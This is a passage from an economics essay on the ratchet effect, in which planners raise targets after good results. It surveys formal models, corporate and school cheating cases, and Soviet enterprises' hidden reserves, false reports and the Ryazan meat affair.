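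The result depends on workers being unable to return once they leave. Gerardi and Maestri also consider a worker who can refuse an offer, sit out a period and come back. Such a worker can credibly hold out for good pay even after the firm knows their ability, and a patient firm can then do almost as well as if it could commit. But this version of the game has many possible outcomes, so the firm may not learn the worker's ability. According to *Progressive Learning* (2017), a planner without commitment can also sometimes learn an agent's ability gradually when productivity fluctuates, though early shocks can determine how well the planner does in the long run.

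### When neither side knows

When a factory installs a new furnace, the managers may know no more about it than the ministry does. *The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2018) examines this case, in which planner and agent start out equally unsure how difficult the job is and both learn from the results. If the managers slack and output is poor, the ministry, which expected them to work hard, will blame the furnace. Only the managers know that they slacked, so they now have private information that they lacked at the start. The next year the ministry will set their pay as though the job were harder than it is, and they will profit from the difference.

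To prevent this, the planner must tie pay more closely to output and compensate a cautious agent for the extra risk. Steeper pay next year also makes it more profitable to mislead the planner this year, so this year's pay must be steeper still. Bhaskar and Mailath prove that, even as both sides learn about the furnace, the gain from slacking grows at least in proportion to the time remaining, so in a very long relationship it is never worth demanding full effort in every period. The proof assumes that the planner can commit to only one period at a time, that pay has no floor after bad results, and that outside job offers depend little on what the results suggest. It also assumes that any result that is evidence of an easy job is also evidence of hard work, so that the planner cannot separate the two. Finally, it needs a technical condition on the results, which always holds if the only outcomes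 are success and failure.

In this model the agent either works or slacks. Bhaskar (2013), in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, let effort vary continuously and found that, without commitment, the planner cannot get any intermediate level of effort in the first period. Incentives steep enough to prevent slacking make the agent overwork, because the agent can collect the reward and quit if the planner decides the job is easy. Bhaskar notes that long-term commitments would solve the problem.

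### Rivals

The able agent in the worked example hides its ability because revealing it would reduce its later earnings to nothing. But if a rival planner would pay 3 for two units from an agent known to be able, the first planner must match the offer, and the agent loses nothing by revealing its ability. Kanemoto and MacLeod (1992), cited by Gerardi and Maestri, argue similarly that competition for experienced workers makes efficient piece rates possible. Charness and colleagues found the same in theory and in the laboratory.

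The competition has to be strong, however. With δ at 10, an agent that reveals its ability must still keep at least 0.9 of the 1 it would earn per period by hiding it. Otherwise the planner has to offer more than 4 for two units at the start, and weak agents will again pretend to be able. Rivals must also be able to see what the agent has produced. When outside offers depend strongly on apparent ability, the incentive in Bhaskar and Mailath's model can reverse, so that agents work harder to look able.

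Bisceglia and Piccolo (2025), in *On the Ratchet Effect with Product Market Competition*, modelled an industry in which firms compete for customers and each owner has a manager with private knowledge of costs. Some owners learn the true costs early, but this does not necessarily increase the industry's output.

### Witnesses

A planner with many agents has a reputation to lose. *Turning the Ratchet* models a planner with an unlimited number of agents, each either able or weak. The planner can commit for only one period at a time, but everyone sees when it breaks a promise, and the able agents who are still hiding their ability then hide it for good. The share of able agents must be low enough that the planner would not simply drop the weak ones, which in the worked example means below four sevenths.

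Suppose the discount rate is 10 per cent a year. An able agent who hides its ability for ever earns 1 a year, worth 11 today, so it must receive at least that much for revealing its ability. The planner can pay it no more than 4 a year for two units without attracting weak agents. That leaves the able agent 2 a year after costs, so the planner must pay 4 a year for a little over seven years. The planner then cuts the pay to 2, which just covers the agent's costs.

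The planner will keep paying for seven years as long as it gains more by waiting another year to break its promises than by breaking them now. Suppose an equally large group of able agents comes forward each year. Waiting a year brings in one more group, which gives the planner an extra 1.5 per agent in every later year, worth about 15 today. It also means paying 2 more than necessary to each agent in the earlier groups whose rewards are still running. There are a little over six such groups, so this costs about 13. The planner therefore keeps its word, and it does so every year because the comparison stays the same. If a second unit were worth only 1.2, the gain would be about 12 and the planner would break its promises. The general theorem rests on the same comparison for very patient players: every able agent eventually comes forward, a few at a time, if the value of the information exceeds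 the cost of the rewards, and none does if it falls short. Larger differences in ability make it easier for the planner to learn, as they do for Freixas and colleagues.

*Turning the Ratchet* predicts that an able worker's pay and workload will jump when the planner discovers their ability, then decline. It cites the large pay cut that the cast of *The Simpsons* accepted in 2011. This is weak evidence, because the cut was meant to keep the show on the air.

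The theorem depends on a steady supply of agents whose ability is unknown. In a fixed, finite set of patient agents, such as a ministry's hundred factories, someone must be the last to reveal their ability. The planner then has nothing more to learn and will stop paying rewards, so the last agent refuses to reveal their ability, then the one before, and so on back to the first. Turnover prevents this by bringing in new agents of unknown ability. If turnover is fast enough, the planner can learn agents' abilities even where the rewards would otherwise cost too much.

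### Whether software can keep a promise better than a ministry

Software removes some of the obstacles that Freixas and colleagues listed. A program can easily calculate a separate ten-year schedule for each of a million agents. Its operator can publish the rule and freeze it, so that each agent can check every new target against it. A frozen program also has no successor that might change the rule.

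A planner that commits to a fixed rule can still ratchet, because the rule itself may raise targets after good results. Weitzman's planner never departs from its announced rule, yet it can still destroy most of the incentive. Similarly, a frozen program that estimates each agent's ability from its output will keep using those estimates to set targets. A limit on how far an able agent's own results can raise its later targets would reassure it, while still allowing targets to change. Freixas and colleagues cite a 1979 paper in which Bengt Holmström found that a planner who can commit does better with an announced procedure for revising targets than with a fixed scheme.

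Like any other planner, the operator is also tempted to save money on every able agent, and it could do this by retraining the program overnight without telling anyone. A ministry has to tell factories about new bonus rules so that they can follow them, but agents who see only their own targets may not be able to tell a retrained program from a busy season. Silent retraining would also remove the protection described in *Turning the Ratchet*, because agents cannot punish a broken promise they haven't noticed.

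An operator using software can therefore commit more credibly than a ministry if outsiders can verify which version is running and the operator would be worse off for changing it. Without those conditions, the operator's commitment may well be less credible than a ministry's. Even an honest operator suffers, because agents who cannot check that the program is unchanged have as much reason to hide their ability as if it had changed.

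## When rising targets lead to rule-breaking

Under the linear bonus in Weitzman's 1980 model, ratcheting makes cheating less attractive. The planner uses the factory's reported output to update the target, so a tonne that the managers invent raises later targets as much as a real one would. At the factory where ratcheting cuts the value of an extra tonne from 60 roubles to 10, the value of an invented tonne falls to 10 too. If the managers put the risk of inventing a tonne at 20 roubles, they would cheat without ratcheting but not with it.

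The same applies to output that managers borrow from next year. Booking a tonne in December instead of January brings the bonus forward by a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that is worth about 5.5 roubles without ratcheting and less than one rouble with it.

Some evidence for this comes from company accounts. Hwang summarises a 2002 study in which Leone and Rock found that budgets rose more after good results than they fell after bad ones, because gains in earnings tended to last, and that this discouraged managers from using accounting discretion to inflate earnings. Ratcheting may instead encourage managers to make results look worse. Makarem and Roberts, in *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Boosts*, found that companies well ahead of the previous year's earnings after three quarters lowered their results before the year ended, through business decisions rather than accounting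 entries. Fear of a higher benchmark would explain this, but the pattern alone doesn't prove the motive.

*Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) quotes a spokesman for Kroger, the parent company of the American supermarket chain Ralphs. The spokesman said that when profits beat the budget, some Ralphs executives had improperly recorded the extra money in other accounts instead of reporting it as income. An auditor who looked only for overstated profits would have missed this.

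### What it takes to make cheating pay

The argument that rising targets lead to exaggeration and unsafe shortcuts needs four premises:

1. Missing the target costs the agent a lot, all at once.
2. The target has passed the lawful limit.
3. The planner is unlikely to discover rule-breaking, or punishes it lightly.
4. The agent cannot quit or renegotiate the target.

Suppose a factory can lawfully produce at most 115 tonnes and its target is 120. The managers can report five tonnes that don't exist, with a one in ten chance of discovery and a penalty of 5,000 roubles, so the expected cost is 500 roubles. Under a linear bonus, the false tonnes would earn them at most 300 roubles, so they report honestly. But if the ministry dismisses managers who miss the target, and the job is worth 2,000 roubles to them, they report the false tonnes. Ratcheting hardly restrains them now. An honest report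 of 115 tonnes would lower the next target to 117.5, but they would be dismissed and only their successors would benefit.

These premises explain why agents break rules in a given year. A spiral, in which rule-breaking raises the target and the higher target leads to more rule-breaking, also requires the planner to count the output of rule-breaking as real. Each of the five assumptions is open to challenge.

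Bonus schemes that sharply punish a near miss can lead managers to break rules. Jensen describes a typical executive bonus that pays nothing below about 80 per cent of the target, a lump sum at that point, and more as performance rises, up to a cap at about 120 per cent. Managers just short of the 80 per cent threshold will try to reach it by legitimate or illegitimate means. At the Korean unit of Lernout & Hauspie, a speech-software company, managers with bonuses tied to sales targets booked fictitious sales. These made up 70 per cent of the unit's nearly $160 million in revenue over ten months.

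But a hurdle tempts only those who are near it. Jensen argues that managers who can't reach it will do the reverse, moving expenses into the current year and revenue out of it, because they have no bonus left to lose and the next one becomes easier to earn. A target that rises fast enough might therefore lead people to give up before they commit fraud. The objection is strong for bonuses but weaker where people can be fired for missing a target, since giving up won't protect them. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by Wells Fargo's independent directors, examined why staff at the American bank had opened accounts without customers' permission. Employees who had broken the rules most often blamed sales pressure, including the fear of dismissal, rather than incentive pay. Jensen also cites goal-setting research which suggests that people will game a target even when no money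 depends on it.

Jensen's remedy resembles the one Weitzman considered in 1976, a fixed rate of pay that ignores the target. This removes the hurdle, but it also restores the full reward for reporting a tonne that was never produced. Jensen accepts that dishonest managers would still exaggerate and that companies would still need good controls and heavy penalties.

A target that follows honest output has no obvious way of rising above the lawful limit. If the adjustment rate is no more than one and there is no fixed increment, each new target lies between the old target and the latest output. A factory that can lawfully make at most 115 tonnes will never face a target above 115 unless it started with one.

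Something else has to push the target over the lawful limit. A fixed yearly increment will do so. With an increment of three tonnes and an adjustment rate of 0.5, the target settles at 121 tonnes, six above honest output. The target can also exceed the limit if the adjustment rate is above one, if a mild winter lets the factory make 120 tonnes once, or if a furnace wears out after the ministry has set the plan. A pooled target may be too high for a factory with worse equipment than the others. Managers may cheat even when the target is below the limit, if inventing a tonne is easier than making one, but they have no honest way to meet a target above it.

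Wells Fargo's sales model called for significant growth every year in the number of products sold. The directors found that allegations of sales misconduct rose fairly steadily from 2007, as the goals became harder to reach, and peaked at the end of 2013. But the number of allegations also depends on how many people are willing to complain, and the peak coincided with a newspaper report on the abuses. The share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum is a better measure. It fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, then exceeded 95 per cent by 2016, after the growth in goals had slowed and the bank had begun to police sales more closely. This is good evidence that unrealistic goals led to bad sales, but weak evidence about ratcheting, because a goal that grows every year under a company-wide plan can become unrealistic even if nobody beat the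 previous one.

A planner who sets targets from past output probably doesn't know how much people can produce without breaking the rules. If a target exceeds that limit, anyone who meets it must have cheated, but the planner can't infer this from their success alone.

Planners may also prefer not to look for rule-breaking. The Governor's Special Investigators' *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* found cheating on a 2009 state test in 44 of the 56 schools it examined, and organised misconduct going back to 2001. According to a passage quoted by the news site Common Dreams (2011), the investigators blamed "unreasonable and excessive pressure to meet targets". The cheating was easy to see once the state had the answer sheets analysed for wrong answers that had been erased and corrected. The analysis flagged schools where more than a fifth of classes had far more of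 these corrections than the state norm, including 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, compared with 54 of about 1,800 elsewhere in Georgia. Yet when the first person to report cheating to the investigators had told superiors months earlier, the district had cleared the wrongdoers and reprimanded the person who reported them.

Most employees can resign rather than break rules to meet an impossible target, but those who do are probably not a random sample. If the scrupulous leave first, the planner sees only the results of those who stay, and the target looks attainable. The directors' report describes high turnover in Wells Fargo's sales organisation, which evidently didn't prevent the abuses.

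Agents could also tell the planner that the target is too high. But the planner has heard this from agents who were holding back, so it has reason to doubt those who are telling the truth. Protesting can also put an agent's job at risk. Jensen cites a lawsuit in which Nina Aversano, who ran North American sales for the telecoms company Lucent, claimed that the chief executive forced her to retire after she warned that growth projections were too high.

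Planners should discount results that look too good, but senior leaders in Wells Fargo's retail bank had a reason to keep counting bad sales, at least for a while. They knew that many accounts were of low quality but tolerated them, partly because they feared that stricter standards would also reduce sales of products that customers used.

When a planner believes every report, false reporting makes the target keep rising only if the planner adds a fixed increment each year or the managers report more than the target. If the factory's managers invent just enough output to reach a target of 120 tonnes, there is no surplus, and the target stays at 120. But with a yearly increment of three tonnes, managers who start at a target of 115 and always report exactly what the plan requires will face a target of 145 after ten years, and 30 of the tonnes they report to meet it will be invented. Had they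 reported honestly, the target would have levelled off at 121.

### How a delivery deadline can pass the lawful limit

Agents may overshoot a target because they want a margin of safety. Suppose a delivery platform gives its riders 40 minutes for a trip. The fastest lawful time is 36 minutes. Running red lights and riding on pavements can save up to five more, so the fastest possible time is 31 minutes. To avoid the consequences of being late, riders aim to arrive two minutes early. After each round, the platform moves the deadline halfway to the average observed time.

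| Round | Deadline | Time taken by riders who keep the margin | Deadline if everyone obeys the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| 2 | 39 | 37 | 39 |
| 3 | 38 | 36 | 38 |
| 4 | 37 | 35 | 37 |
| 5 | 36 | 34 | 36.5 |
| 6 | 35 | 33 | 36.25 |
| 7 | 34 | 32 | 36.13 |
| 8 | 33 | 31 | 36.06 |
| 9 | 32 | 31 | 36.03 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 31 | 36.02 |

For three rounds, the riders keep their two-minute margin lawfully. In the fourth, the deadline is 37 minutes, so keeping that margin means finishing in 35, which is possible only with shortcuts. A lawful rider would still arrive with a minute to spare. Riders therefore start breaking the law while the deadline can still be met lawfully, and their faster times push it past the lawful limit. By the sixth round, the deadline is 35 minutes and a rider who obeys the law is always late. The deadline eventually settles near 31 minutes, where riders take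 every available shortcut and have no margin left.

If everyone obeys the law, the deadline approaches 36 minutes but never goes below it. The platform follows the same rule when riders break the law, but the deadline then falls too low because the times it observes after the third round include shortcuts. The platform can't tell from a delivery time of 35 minutes how the rider achieved it. A floor of 36 minutes would stop the process, but the platform doesn't know where to set it.

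Even a minority of rule-breakers can push the deadline below what lawful riders can meet. Suppose one rider in five uses shortcuts to keep the margin while the rest ride as fast as the law allows. The deadline settles at 35.5 minutes, and four fifths of the riders are half a minute late on every trip. If half the riders use shortcuts, it settles at 34. Some of the lawful riders will presumably then start using shortcuts or quit, and either response lowers the average further.

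Pooled targets have a cost that didn't appear in the factory model. A rider with a personal deadline who looked ahead would stop arriving early, because a rider who always takes exactly 40 minutes keeps a 40-minute deadline, and the spiral would never start. Under a pooled deadline no rider has that reason to slow down, so pooling protects the incentive to take shortcuts as well as the incentive to work.

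How far a spiral goes depends on the kind of rule-breaking. Shortcuts on the road can cut a rider's delivery time only to 31 minutes, but there is no limit to the tonnes a manager can invent. If managers always report two tonnes more than the target, it will rise by one tonne a year for as long as the ministry believes them. The rider example leaves out much that matters to actual riders, such as weather and slow restaurants. Many agents also respond to a ratchet without breaking any rules. Bojilov and colleagues documented that salespeople at the Chilean drinks company, where commission rose gradually with sales, responded by selling more slowly.

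### A planner who expects manipulation

Unlike the naive delivery platform, the planner in *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) knows that agents may manipulate the measure and allows for it. The paper's main example is an investor who funds a start-up that only the start-up itself knows to be viable or unviable. The investor sees a noisy stream of performance figures, such as user numbers. A viable start-up's figures grow at a steady average rate. An unviable one's figures don't grow unless it secretly pays to boost them, and if it boosts them fully, the investor can't tell it from a viable one. Chances to withdraw the money arrive at random, and the investor wants to withdraw only if the start-up is unviable.

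The investor withdraws once the start-up's reputation falls below a certain point. An unviable start-up that cares little about the future never boosts its figures. A patient one boosts them when its reputation is middling, since it has no need to when its reputation is very good and little hope when it is very bad. In one of the paper's numerical cases, boosting begins when the investor puts the chance that the start-up is unviable at about 20 per cent. It peaks at about 57 per cent, where the investor decides to withdraw, and stops at about 63 per cent. Boosting is never complete, because an investor who expected complete boosting would ignore the figures, and the start-up would then gain nothing by boosting them.

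In the model, if the investor can act quickly, average performance improves just before the investor withdraws. Ekmekci and colleagues mention Theranos, the blood-testing company, which claimed annual revenue of $100 million in 2014 when the real figure was $100,000. A few famous failures don't test the prediction, because start-ups whose rising figures were genuine don't become famous for it. Still, the reasoning suggests that a planner should be more sceptical of a sudden improvement by an agent close to dismissal than of the same improvement by one who is secure.

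More accurate figures can leave the investor worse off. If the figures contained almost no noise, even a short spell without boosting would expose an unviable start-up, so it would boost nearly all the time. The investor would allow for this and learn almost nothing that could change its decision. Ekmekci and colleagues prove that, as the noise vanishes, the investor ends up no better off than with no figures. Figures that were pure noise would be equally useless, so the investor does best with some noise but not too much, though the theorem doesn't give the best amount. Noise also helped in Hwang's model, but by making the planner give less weight to each result.

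This result holds only if the investor can withdraw fairly quickly. Suppose the funding is worth 2 a year to an unviable start-up that doesn't boost and 1 a year to one that does, and the discount rate is 10 per cent a year. If the investor takes more than ten years on average to withdraw, the start-up would rather let the investor find out that it is unviable and collect 2 a year until the funding stops. More precise figures then help the investor. If boosting consumed nine tenths of the funding's value instead of half, the threshold would be about thirteen months. For the same reason, an investor with very precise figures can sometimes gain by deciding more slowly.

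The start-up also boosts its figures almost fully when both sides care a great deal about the future, and the investor again does no better than with no figures. Ekmekci and colleagues call this a strong form of the ratchet effect. The name fits loosely, since no target rises and the start-up exaggerates its ability, whereas the able firms in Freixas and colleagues' model hide theirs. In both models, the planner cannot promise to disregard what it learns. If the investor alone becomes very patient, the result reverses, because the investor can wait until the truth emerges.

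Cheating can therefore happen even when the planner isn't gullible. The start-up keeps inflating its figures even though the investor allows for it, because the investor would discount honest figures too. False output keeps pushing targets up only if the planner is gullible or finds it convenient to act that way. A planner who discounts the figures correctly avoids this spiral, but may be left with useless figures.

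### When the planner pays more for a bad measure

Agents can also improve a measure without falsifying anything, by neglecting whatever it leaves out. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) models an agent who divides effort among several tasks over two periods. The planner can see the agent's true contribution but cannot base a contract on it, because no court could verify it. So the planner pays a bonus on a measure that gives some tasks too much weight and others too little. Neither side knows the agent's ability at the start, and first-period results change what the planner offers in the second period.

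Good results strengthen the agent's bargaining position, which raises pay in the later offer. But they also lead the planner to expect to pay the agent a larger bonus, so the planner cuts the fixed salary to match, which works like a higher target. If the cut is larger than the raise from bargaining power, the agent has a reason to contribute less.

Suppose that quality and quantity matter equally and the bonus depends only on quantity. Let zero effort stand for the care that the agent takes without any incentive. If later pay doesn't depend on first-period results, the best bonus for a risk-neutral agent induces one unit of effort on quantity and none on quality, which yields half of what ideal effort would. Now suppose that ratcheting costs the agent 0.2 for each unit of true contribution. Under Kaarbøe and Olsen's formula, the planner should raise the effective bonus by 20 per cent. Effort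 on quantity returns to one unit, but effort on quality falls to −0.2, so the agent takes less care than with no incentive at all. The yield falls to 28 per cent of the ideal.

In this model, ratcheting worsens the distortion partly because of how the planner responds. When the planner sees effort fall, it compensates with its only tool, a bonus based on a flawed measure. The model doesn't include any rules to break, but the neglected task could easily be a safety check.

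Abolishing the bonus wouldn't necessarily help. Kaarbøe and Olsen note that teachers may teach to the test even when no payment depends on the scores, because good scores can bring a higher salary or a better class later. When the prospect of such rewards already misdirects effort, the planner does better with a bonus that counteracts this than with one based on a perfectly accurate measure. It can also do better by promoting people on verifiable results alone and ignoring what else it knows about them, even though it will sometimes promote the less able candidate.

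## What Soviet enterprises did under rising plans

Soviet planners used the phrase "from the achieved level" to describe basing a new target on the last result. According to Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, this meant adding an arbitrary increment to the previous output. If a factory made 100 tonnes last year and the increment is three tonnes, this year's plan is 103. If it then makes 106, next year's plan is 109. Igor Birman, an economist who had worked in Soviet planning before he emigrated, described the practice in 1978, and Weitzman modelled it mathematically in 1980.

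The rule adds the whole surplus to the next plan, so the adjustment rate is one. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, Weitzman's formula leaves a director about 9 per cent of the bonus on an extra tonne, which gave directors a reason to hold back. The rule also gave them a reason to cheat, because the increase could push a plan past the lawful limit.

### Plans that kept changing

The Politburo set priorities, and planners turned them into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. The planners knew very little about any single factory, and last year's output was often the best information they had. In the early 1930s, the most comprehensive tables at Gosplan, the state planning commission, covered only thirty raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery.

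Gregory and Harrison, who surveyed research in the archives that opened after the Soviet collapse, report that planning was much less orderly than textbooks used to suggest when they described a single annual plan that legally bound the enterprise. Historians who searched the ministries' files for the Stalin years found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939. Everything else was a draft, and almost any superior could change it. Some large enterprises near Moscow told Gosplan's representatives that they had not seen an annual plan for years.

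Many of these changes were unrelated to ratcheting. One factory had to raise its output at once because another had fallen short, and it would have received the same order regardless of its own performance. Superiors also cut plans that enterprises were about to miss. A director who could count on such a cut in November had less to fear from an impossible plan in January.

In 1980 the economist David Granick argued that Soviet statistics disproved the ratchet. Michael Keren replied in *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* (1982), arguing that Granick's own Soviet sources supported it. He also cited data from East Germany, where planners adjusted targets after the event, partly in response to performance.

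Late changes to targets make ratcheting hard to detect with statistics. Suppose planners base a factory's target on last year's output, then move it during the year towards what the factory is actually producing. The final targets will follow this year's output closely and last year's only loosely, even though planners used last year's output to set the original targets. Late cuts also make false reports less necessary, because a failing factory can get a lower plan instead. But they give factories another reason to hold back output, since a factory gains from appearing to struggle.

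### The difference between 99 and 100 per cent

A director's most important target was 100 per cent of the plan. According to Joseph Berliner's 1957 study of Soviet managers, cited in *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 per cent. Other managers at the factory shared in the bonus, so a director who met the plan also earned their loyalty. Repeated failure could lead to reprimands, reassignment and lasting damage to a career.

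An invented example shows how rising plans affect a director who looks ahead. A factory can make 106 tonnes this year and three more each year after that. Its first plan is 100 tonnes, and each later plan is the previous year's output plus three tonnes. The director receives 30 per cent of a year's salary for meeting the plan, another 2 per cent for each tonne above it, and nothing for falling short. In the third year a supplier fails to deliver, so the factory can make five tonnes less.

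| Year | Most it can make | Plan if the director only ever meets it | Bonus | Plan if the director always makes the most | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 100 | 30% | 100 | 42% |
| 2 | 109 | 103 | 30% | 109 | 30% |
| 3 | 107 | 106 | 30% | 112 | 0 |
| 4 | 115 | 109 | 30% | 110 | 40% |
| Total | | | 120% | | 112% |

The cautious director earns more over the four years but produces 19 tonnes less. The hidden six tonnes let the factory meet its plan even when the supplier fails. The other director has no such reserve and ends the third year five tonnes short.

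That director can also falsely report producing the five tonnes. The bonus for the third year is then 30 per cent instead of nothing. The next plan rises to 115, which the factory can just meet, and the bonuses for the four years total 132 per cent. Lying earns the director more than holding back output, as long as nobody punishes it, but it leaves the factory with no reserve for the next failed delivery.

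### Hidden reserves

Berliner's evidence came from interviews with people who had left the Soviet Union. *Factory and Manager in an Era of Reform* summarises their accounts of managers hoarding plant capacity, labour and stocks of materials in the 1930s and 1940s. It presents hoarding as a sensible response to taut output plans and chronic supply shortages.

Shortages alone could explain much of the hoarding. A factory that can't rely on its steel deliveries will keep spare steel even if its plan never changes. The Hungarian economist János Kornai argued that socialist firms had an insatiable demand for inputs because the state covered their losses, an arrangement he called the soft budget constraint. Gregory and Harrison report a good deal of archival support for this account. Hoarding is therefore weak evidence of the ratchet effect.

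The secrecy around reserves is better evidence, because a manager insuring against late deliveries would need to hide a reserve from the ministry only if the ministry was likely to raise the plan or take the reserve away. Harrison explains that managers hid their reserves partly because planners who knew about them would have ordered the factory to use them. In the files he studied, a textile factory near Vladimir met its plan in 1952 with equipment that the planners had not authorised, and a building-materials factory near Moscow used extra workers in the same way. Such cases rarely came to light, and did so only because an insider had reported some other abuse, such as corruption or nepotism. The small number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how many factories had reserves.

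Ministries hid capacity too. A ministry was Gosplan's agent but also the planner for its own factories. Gregory and Harrison describe ministries that proposed modest targets to Gosplan while quietly setting tougher ones for their enterprises. The ministry could then still meet its own plan if some factories failed. Ministries also submitted proposals at the last minute and withheld figures on grounds of national security. In April 1933 Gosplan complained that the plans it received were too incomplete to use.

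How closely managers kept to the plan may be another sign that they were holding back. Harrison found 16 cases of false reporting in which the files give the percentage managers claimed. The lowest claim was 100 per cent and the median was 100.9. Because bonuses for overfulfilment were generous, Harrison takes this as support for Weitzman's prediction that managers would avoid beating the plan. But managers who lied had another reason to stop there. Lying to reach 100 per cent saved the whole bonus, while claiming more added a little money and made the lie easier to spot. These 16 cases are not enough to separate the two motives.

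### False reports, poor quality and late rushes

In everyday speech, Russians called the false output that managers added to their reports *pripiski*, or "add-ons". For decades, outsiders learned almost all they knew about the practice from émigrés and the Soviet press. Former officials and managers told interviewers that small falsifications were everywhere, but large ones were rare because everyone was checking all the time. Harrison points out that the authorities allowed only fairly junior staff to emigrate, and many of them knew about the frauds second-hand. Censors also chose which cases the press could report.

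Harrison's study covers the years 1943 to 1962 and uses two sets of secret files. The first comes from a crackdown on false reporting that began with a government decree in July 1946. About 160 trials followed between October 1946 and June 1947, and the justice ministries sent Moscow summaries of 59. The second comes from the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated wrongdoing by party members. It looked into 101 complaints of plan fraud over the twenty years and upheld 88.

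These frauds were large, averaging 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party investigations, where the files record the size. The émigrés may still have been right that most falsification was small, since petty cases were unlikely to reach a court or a commission in Moscow. Harrison estimates that the authorities may have recorded only about one minor fraud in a thousand. That figure assumes the same ratio of minor to major offences as in surveys of misconduct among scientists, so it is little more than an illustration.

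The files are good evidence of how managers cheated, but they have other gaps that make them poor evidence of how many did. Russia's justice ministry summarised only about a quarter of its 121 trials, and it probably favoured the serious ones. Half of the party cases came from within 555 kilometres of Moscow, where only a fifth of the population lived. Nobody knows how the commission chose which complaints to pursue, and there are no comparable figures after 1962.

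**Borrowing from next month.** Tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk reported on 31 August 1943 that it had met its August plan in full, but it finished the August tanks on 15 September. By the end of September, 44 per cent of that month's plan was still outstanding, and the regional party secretary told the director to make it up by 5 October. The factory reported success on 2 October but finished the tanks on the 15th. It reported no output for the first half of October, because Moscow had already counted everything it was making. The scheme seems to have collapsed when the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers, who knew the truth, began to grumble.

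Berliner's interviewees said managers would also "prolong the day", counting output from the start of the next month toward the current month's plan. The factory still has to produce what it has reported, so the annual total can still be correct. But a factory that starts each month behind has to rush at the end of it, and one more late delivery may make it impossible to catch up.

**Lowering quality.** Chelyabinsk's builders finished more than half of their 1960 housing plan in December, as they had in the two previous years. In the last days of the year, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as complete although they lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roofs. Repairs had already cost 16 million roubles for homes added in 1958 and 11 million for those added in 1959. A lower plan had not prevented cheating in 1959, when the city illegally cut its own construction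 plan, still failed to complete it, and shared out a bonus of a million roubles.

When targets were set in roubles, factories could also evade the plan by charging more to meet them. Gregory and Harrison found that producers pushed constantly for higher prices, often by introducing "new" products that had no fixed price yet. At one aircraft factory in 1934, managers were reprimanded for poor work and, days later, rewarded for meeting the plan in roubles.

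In 1960 officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine were short of potatoes for the state. They gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tonnes that didn't exist but that the farms would supposedly store until spring, and paid them 340 roubles a tonne. Under the agreement, farms that failed to deliver would buy the potatoes back at 700 roubles a tonne. In spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they bought them back on those terms and lost 720,000 roubles between them. But they had met their plan, and the procurement office could report a healthy volume of trade. Elsewhere, officials sent farm managers to buy butter in city shops and sell it to the state a second time.

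A supplier can't easily get away with this alone, because its customers will notice that nothing has arrived. Of the 88 proven party cases, 23 involved a buyer or local officials as full partners, nearly all of them in farming.

Penalties were usually light enough to make cheating worth the risk. In four out of five party cases, the offender faced reassignment or something milder. Local party leaders had their own plans to meet, and they often knew about the cheating and kept it secret. The exception was the crackdown of 1946–47, when courts convicted 242 of 249 defendants in the first four months and sentenced four people to death. Such trials had nearly stopped by the end of 1947.

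The party's fraud cases came in three waves, which peaked during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. Harrison argues that fraud itself increased, not just the attention paid to it, because the average fraud became larger as the number of cases rose, whereas a crackdown would have caught more small frauds. The waves don't match changes in economic conditions, and the largest came during years of steady growth. Harrison suggests that managers copied each other once they saw others getting away with it. The last wave also coincided with Nikita Khrushchev's campaign for meat, which raised targets very differently from an annual plan.

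### Coal, meat and cotton

On 31 August 1935 Aleksei Stakhanov, a miner in the Donbas, cut 102 tonnes of coal in one shift, about fourteen times the norm. Helpers propped up the roof behind him, a job that miners usually did themselves. Newspapers celebrated the feat, and workers in other industries set their own records. In 1936 the authorities raised work norms across industry, often by a fifth or more.

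Targets did rise after Stakhanovites set output records. The government treated the records as proof that the old norms were too low, though it had revised norms before and would probably have raised some of them anyway. The burden fell mostly on other workers. Record-breakers earned a great deal because piece rates rose steeply above the norm, while their colleagues had to meet the higher norms without the helpers or the best tools. One person's effort makes little difference to a pooled target based on an average. But when the best performance sets the norm for everyone, a single enthusiast can raise it, so the others have a strong reason to stop that person. Some workers did threaten or attack Stakhanovites.

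Stalin lost interest in the movement for other reasons. Gregory and Harrison report that the high earnings of record-breakers made other workers feel entitled to more and threatened to cause inflation. Attempts to raise norms as productivity rose continued to provoke conflict in the factories.

In December 1958 Khrushchev launched a drive to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which meant raising national deliveries from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Ryazan province, south-east of Moscow, started the Ryazan affair when he pledged to triple the province's deliveries in one year. Khrushchev publicly endorsed the pledge, and other regions made their own.

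Farms slaughtered breeding stock and even horses. Officials counted future deliveries as already made and bought meat in neighbouring provinces to resell to the state. One province could buy from its neighbours for a while, but not when every province was looking for meat. By October 1960 Ryazan's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and owed 350 million. Many farmers stopped going to work because the farms couldn't pay them. The affair became a public scandal in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, and a few other officials involved went on trial.

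The Larionov case is evidence of what happens when a target far exceeds what can be produced lawfully and everyone above the agent wants to believe the reports. It is not evidence that a ratchet leads to fraud, because Larionov's target was not a response to anything Ryazan's farms had achieved. A ratchet may have started afterwards, since the province made an even larger pledge for 1960 after its false success in 1959. Harrison argues that if Larionov had cheated less and slaughtered more, the pledge would have done even greater damage to the herds and left consumers worse off in the end.

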